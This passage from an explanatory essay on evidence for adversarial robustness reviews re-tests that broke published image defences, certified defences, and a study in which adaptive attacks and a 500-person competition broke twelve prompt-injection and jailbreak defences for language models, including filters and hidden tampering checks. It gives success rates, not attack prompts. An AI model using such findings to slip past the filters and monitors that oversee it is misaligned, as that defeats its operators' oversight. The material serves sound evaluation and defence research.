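This means that the claim cannot be true of every possible classifier. Robustness depends on whether the network accepts wrong images close to photographs, and the dimension of the whole set measures this only indirectly. The claim could still hold for networks trained by standard methods. To make it testable, Salvatore and colleagues would have to specify those methods, a robust accuracy and a maximum dimension. The existing networks have reached 70% robust accuracy with a dimension about 25 times that of the photographs.

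### Language models that reason for longer

Trends in language models are harder to interpret, because the attacker usually has no fixed budget. Comparing successive products also can't isolate the effect of size, since companies change the training data, safety training and filters at the same time.

The amount of reasoning is easier to vary, because experimenters can change it without retraining the model. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* varied it in o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. In many of the tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models used more computation on each answer, though some attacks kept working. The models had received no adversarial training for those tasks.

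The falling success rates show that the models' vulnerability to those attacks depended partly on how long they reasoned. They don't show how secure the models are against attackers in general. A low success rate on a given set of attacks is like a high AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, except that a language model's attacker can also change the length, wording and purpose of the text. If longer reasoning had made no difference, that would have been equally limited evidence of an inherent weakness, because the cause could have been a limit that applies to every language model or a model that had never learned to use its reasoning to check for attacks.

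## What an unbroken defence would show

Nearly every defence that later failed had first passed its developers' own tests, in which developers tend to reuse existing attacks. Several teams have re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks, and their results suggest how much confidence to place in a defence that survives.

### The record of re-tested defences

Four re-tests cover 44 defences in total. In the earliest, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested defences from leading machine-learning conferences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested defences for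 language models.

| Re-test | What the defences protect | Tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Classifiers, by detecting adversarial inputs | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Image classifiers | 9 | 7, one of them only partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Classifiers | 13 | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Language models | 12 | 12 |

The attackers mostly chose which defences to test, so the total of 42 out of 44 is not the failure rate of defences in general. The 2018 re-test comes closest to a full count. It covers every defence at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four re-tests, so the record partly reflects the skill of a small circle of attackers.

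The seven defences that failed in 2018 shared a weakness. Standard attacks search for a harmful change by following the gradient, and these defences made the gradient useless while leaving the adversarial examples in place. Seven failures with one cause are closer to a single trial than to seven. The table compares some of the developers' figures with the results of adaptive attacks:

| Defence | Re-test | Robust accuracy reported | After an adaptive attack |
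|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values as ones and zeros | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Recoding plus adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming images before classifying them | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding images at random | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing each image with a more typical one nearby | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with help from an earlier network | 2018 | 16% | 15% |
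| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer | 2020 | 13.1% | 0% |
| Strongest signals plus adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Both combined defences were worse than the older method, adversarial training alone, which had about 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The added component had weakened the attacks used in training, so the networks were less protected against stronger ones.

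The recoding defence also bears on Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Its developers meant it to reduce that linearity, but Athalye and colleagues found no measurable gain over an ordinary network. This result counts against the claim only if the recoding made the network less linear, which is unclear.

Both of the defences that held in 2018 use adversarial training. The claimed robust accuracy of one was only 16%. The other is the method of Madry and colleagues, whose network RobustBench now lists at 44.04% robust accuracy, about three points below the 2018 figure. Someone who knew only about the seven failures might have concluded that no defence works, even though a partly effective one had appeared at the same conference.

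Tramèr and colleagues report that by 2020 developers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. They still broke all thirteen defences they examined. One was reported to detect 71.4% of attacks but detected none. In most cases accuracy fell to that of a network with no defence. Tramèr and colleagues told the developers about the results, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

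The sample is reasonably fair for this purpose. Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence for each idea, to avoid breaking the same thing repeatedly, and published the result for every one they picked. Their attacks used only techniques that were already known, so the developers could have found the weaknesses themselves. This suggests that a developer's own adaptive test adds little confidence in a defence.

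But they explicitly decline to conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless, since another version of the technique might improve robustness. A break shows that a particular system does not withstand a particular kind of attacker, but not whether a different system could.

### A prize for 90 unbroken days

Paying strangers to attack a defence is one way to make the test more informative. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would do this. The task was to decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. People almost never get this wrong, and ordinary classifiers can do it perfectly on normal test images.

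Attackers could submit any picture, including a new photograph, a realistic computer rendering or an edited image. The picture counted only if at least three human judges were all sure that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and to fill at least half of the picture. The contest therefore used the true-label definition of an adversarial example, and the judges supplied the true labels, which most experiments lack.

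A defending model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain if a picture looked suspicious. It lost if it gave the wrong answer to even one valid picture. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, without a mistake. Defenders had to publish their code, training method and finished model, so attackers could study a defence on their own computers for as long as they liked before submitting a picture.

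Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that stayed unbroken for 90 days, and the other half to successful attackers. The organisers had not yet decided the size of the prizes. The 90 days would begin when a defence was "staked", meaning someone had put up a small reward for breaking it. A review board would stake the most promising entries, but a team could also stake its own and get the money back if nobody broke the defence. The organisers would publish new attacks each week. Before paying the main prize, the board would re-examine every picture that the judges had rejected, in case one was a valid attack.

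A winning defence would have been evidence against the sweeping claim that no classifier can avoid confident mistakes on arbitrary pictures. It would not have shown high robust accuracy in the usual sense, because a model could avoid confident mistakes on altered pictures by abstaining on all of them. An attacker could then make it abstain on any picture of a bird by changing a few pixels.

Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that the contest would open only after defenders had beaten a fixed set of attacks. Two attacks in this warm-up changed pixels, and a third moved or rotated the picture. The warm-up scored each model on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about. An ordinary network scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but 1.6% and 4.0% under the two pixel attacks.

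In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a model that scored 100% on every test. This score is much weaker evidence than surviving 90 days in the contest would have been, because the defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had shown that a few lines of code could completely stop both pixel attacks by adding random noise and hiding the model's confidence, without solving the underlying problem.

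The contest itself apparently never began. In a status note from April 2020, the organisers were still checking the winning warm-up entry and preparing to launch. The note is in a copy of the contest's repository on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. According to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, the repository has not changed since 17 September 2020. The organisers kept the leaderboard there and planned weekly rounds, so a launch would almost certainly have left a record in it. So the absence of a winner is no evidence that the task was impossible.

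### How much survival should count

If the contest had run and one defence had survived, the chance that it was robust would depend on how many fragile defences would also have survived. Suppose there were 100 defences, of which 5 were robust and 95 had a weakness that a good enough attacker could find. The robust ones always last 90 days. If 10% of the fragile ones also last, there are 5 robust survivors and on average 9.5 fragile ones, so the probability that a given survivor is robust is 5/14.5, or about 34%. If half of the fragile ones last, the probability is 5/52.5, or just under 10%.

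| Fragile defences that survive | Robust survivors | Fragile survivors | Chance that a survivor is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 50% | 5 | 47.5 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.95 | 84% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but past results give some idea of which row fits each test. Almost all the defences in the 2020 re-test had survived adaptive attacks by their own developers, yet every one was fragile. Passing the developers' own test therefore belongs near the top of the table, with surviving a serious attempt by experienced attackers much lower down.

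Surviving longer makes a defence more credible only if attackers try new ideas in that time. If they spend a second 90 days repeating the ideas that failed in the first, the chance that a surviving defence is robust stays at 34%. If a fresh team would independently break 90% of the remaining fragile defences, the chance rises to 84%. With the lighter effort, which breaks only half of them in each 90-day period, reaching 34% would take about ten months, even if every period brought new ideas.

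The result also depends on the starting assumption that 5% of defences are robust. If only 1% are, surviving the tougher test raises the probability that a defence is robust to about 9%, but if 20% are, it rises to 71%. The starting figure should probably be higher for a variation on adversarial training than for a new way of disrupting gradients, because defences that disrupt gradients have failed so often.

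The share of fragile defences that survive attack is the hardest number to obtain, because a fragile defence that nobody has broken looks like a robust one. Contest organisers could estimate it by secretly entering defences with flaws they already knew about. If attackers broke 18 of 20 such defences, the share would be roughly 10%, provided the planted flaws were about as hard to find as real ones.

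Attack effort plays a different role here than in everyday security. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second, if both are equally breakable. This is right if the question is whether adversarial examples exist. But how long attackers have searched without breaking a defence still matters as evidence, because a long and competent search would probably have found a weakness if there were one.

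### Defences that come with a proof

A certified defence's guarantee doesn't depend on how hard anyone has tried to break it. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for changes measured by ℓ2 distance.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by a vote. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the most common answer has a share p_a of the votes, the runner-up has a share p_b, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the answer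 cannot change for any alteration with an ℓ2 length below

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into standard deviations. If 90% of the noisy copies come out as "cat" and 10% as "dog", and σ is 0.5, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64. An attacker who spread that distance evenly across a CIFAR-10 photograph could change each value by about three of the 255 brightness steps.

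The proof works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the image. When an attacker alters the image slightly, the whole cloud moves but still overlaps heavily with its old position, so most of the votes can't change. In the example, an alteration of length 0.5 could lower the share for "cat" from 90% to 61% at worst. At a length of 0.64, the worst case is a tie. The proof holds regardless of how the underlying classifier works or how clever the attacker is.

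The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the distance that can be guaranteed. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, one could be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above about 99.993%. With σ at 0.5, that gives a guaranteed distance of about 1.9. More noise would increase this distance but make the image harder to recognise.

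Most classifiers perform poorly with so much noise. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, before classifying it. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned images differ more from the originals as the noise increases, which leads the classifier to make errors. They trained the classifier on the noise patterns on which it performed worst, and they report the best certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They left the guarantee unchanged, so the earlier, lower scores came at least partly from the training method.

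A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how quickly its scores can change. If its Lipschitz constant is L, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, gives the guaranteed distance as

M / (L√2),

where M is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. A gap of 0.71 with L = 1 guarantees a distance of about 0.5. An ordinary network may have a gap of 10, but if its constant is 1,000, the guaranteed distance is only 0.007. This guarantee needs no sampling and has no chance of error from it.

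A useful value of L is hard to find. Calculating it exactly is generally intractable, so developers multiply the limits for each layer to get an upper bound. For a network with 20 layers, each of which can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, even if the real constant is far smaller. A guaranteed distance close to zero may therefore result only from an overestimate of L. Developers avoid this by building layers that rotate the data without stretching it, which keeps the product at 1. They also have to train for large score gaps, or the guaranteed distances will be correct but tiny.

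Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and that making them larger soon stopped helping. Their new design has 1 to 2 billion parameters and kept improving with size. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The earlier plateau therefore came from those designs, much as the plateau in adversarial training without added images came from how researchers used the data. Hu and colleagues also claim the best results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, although their certificates, which have no sampling error, are not directly comparable with those from randomized smoothing.

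The budgets are small. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by less than one brightness step. An attacker who may change every value by the usual 4/255 can make a change about six times as large in ℓ2 distance. For CIFAR-10, guaranteeing the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with an ℓ2 certificate would require a certified distance of about 1.74, close to the most that 100,000 copies could certify in the example above.

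*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives another example, for changes measured by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all the values. It reports certified accuracies of 84% and 85% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, on two small computers. That budget is about 127 brightness steps for the whole picture, which the attacker may apply to one value or divide among many. At a budget of 3, or 765 steps, certified accuracy was 76% to 77%. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 uses far more, 24,576 steps.

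Certificates like these refute any claim that every classifier fails on most photographs under attacks of that size. For example, they show that an attacker can't fool every CIFAR-10 classifier on most images by changing a single value by up to half the brightness range. They don't refute the same claim about changes of 8/255 to every value, and they don't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or photographs the object from another angle.

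*LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a classifier has certificates for 60% of images and the best attack leaves it correct on 70%, its true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. A better attack or a tighter proof can narrow this range. The robustness ceiling must also be at least 60%, since the best possible classifier does at least as well as this one. But the ceiling could be higher than 70%, because another classifier might resist the attack.

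### Language models and attackers without a budget

These certificates limit the distance between two images, so they offer little against an attacker who can rewrite a whole prompt. Evidence about the security of language models therefore comes mostly from attempts to break them. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested defences of four kinds:

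| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate filter to block suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
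| Runs a hidden check for signs of tampering | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Earlier tests had found much lower attack success rates. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a standard set of prepared attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%. MELON relies partly on attackers not knowing about its hidden check, but this secrecy gave only modest protection. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew how it worked.

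The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them, with one person's success enough to count for the group. A single attacker would presumably do worse, but the result shows that withstanding an automated attack is weak evidence that a defence would withstand human attackers. On image classifiers, though, simple programs usually find adversarial examples better than people do.

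The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. These counts can't rank the defences, because participants may have tried some of them more often than others. The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable either, since the researchers kept each defence's original test where they could. PIGuard's 71% may reflect the difficulty of its test as well as a better filter.

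The twelve failures are weaker evidence of inherent vulnerability in language models than they look. Each shows that one defence on one model failed against an attacker with few limits. Some of those models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest available. The defences that relied on training also trained models against known or weak attacks. The same approach had failed for image classifiers, but adversarial training partly worked once developers searched for the strongest attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues draw this parallel, which leaves open the possibility that a similar method could work for text.

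Even for images, adversarial training is hard to apply to large models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes. Both problems affect deployed chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, and no existing defence combines practical robustness with formal proofs of it at that scale.

Any test of a deployed model, including public bounties and tests by government institutes, is harder to interpret if readers don't know how much effort the attackers made. An unclaimed reward is good evidence that a system is hard to break if 200 experienced attackers each spent a week on it, but almost no evidence if most participants gave up after an hour. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the company's announcement leaves out the hours spent, the participants' skill and what they knew about the system.

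A successful attack is just as ambiguous without this information. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take. By their standard, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors is broken, which is reasonable for a system that guards something valuable. The same defence might still stop most casual attackers, and the researchers accept that filters are useful for this.

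Disagreements about what counts as harm affect some tests more than others. Ten of the twelve defences guard against attempts to redirect the model, and it is usually easy to check whether those attempts succeed. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, so a strict judge of harm may record a break where a lenient one would not. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges can be fooled in the same ways as the models they assess, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.
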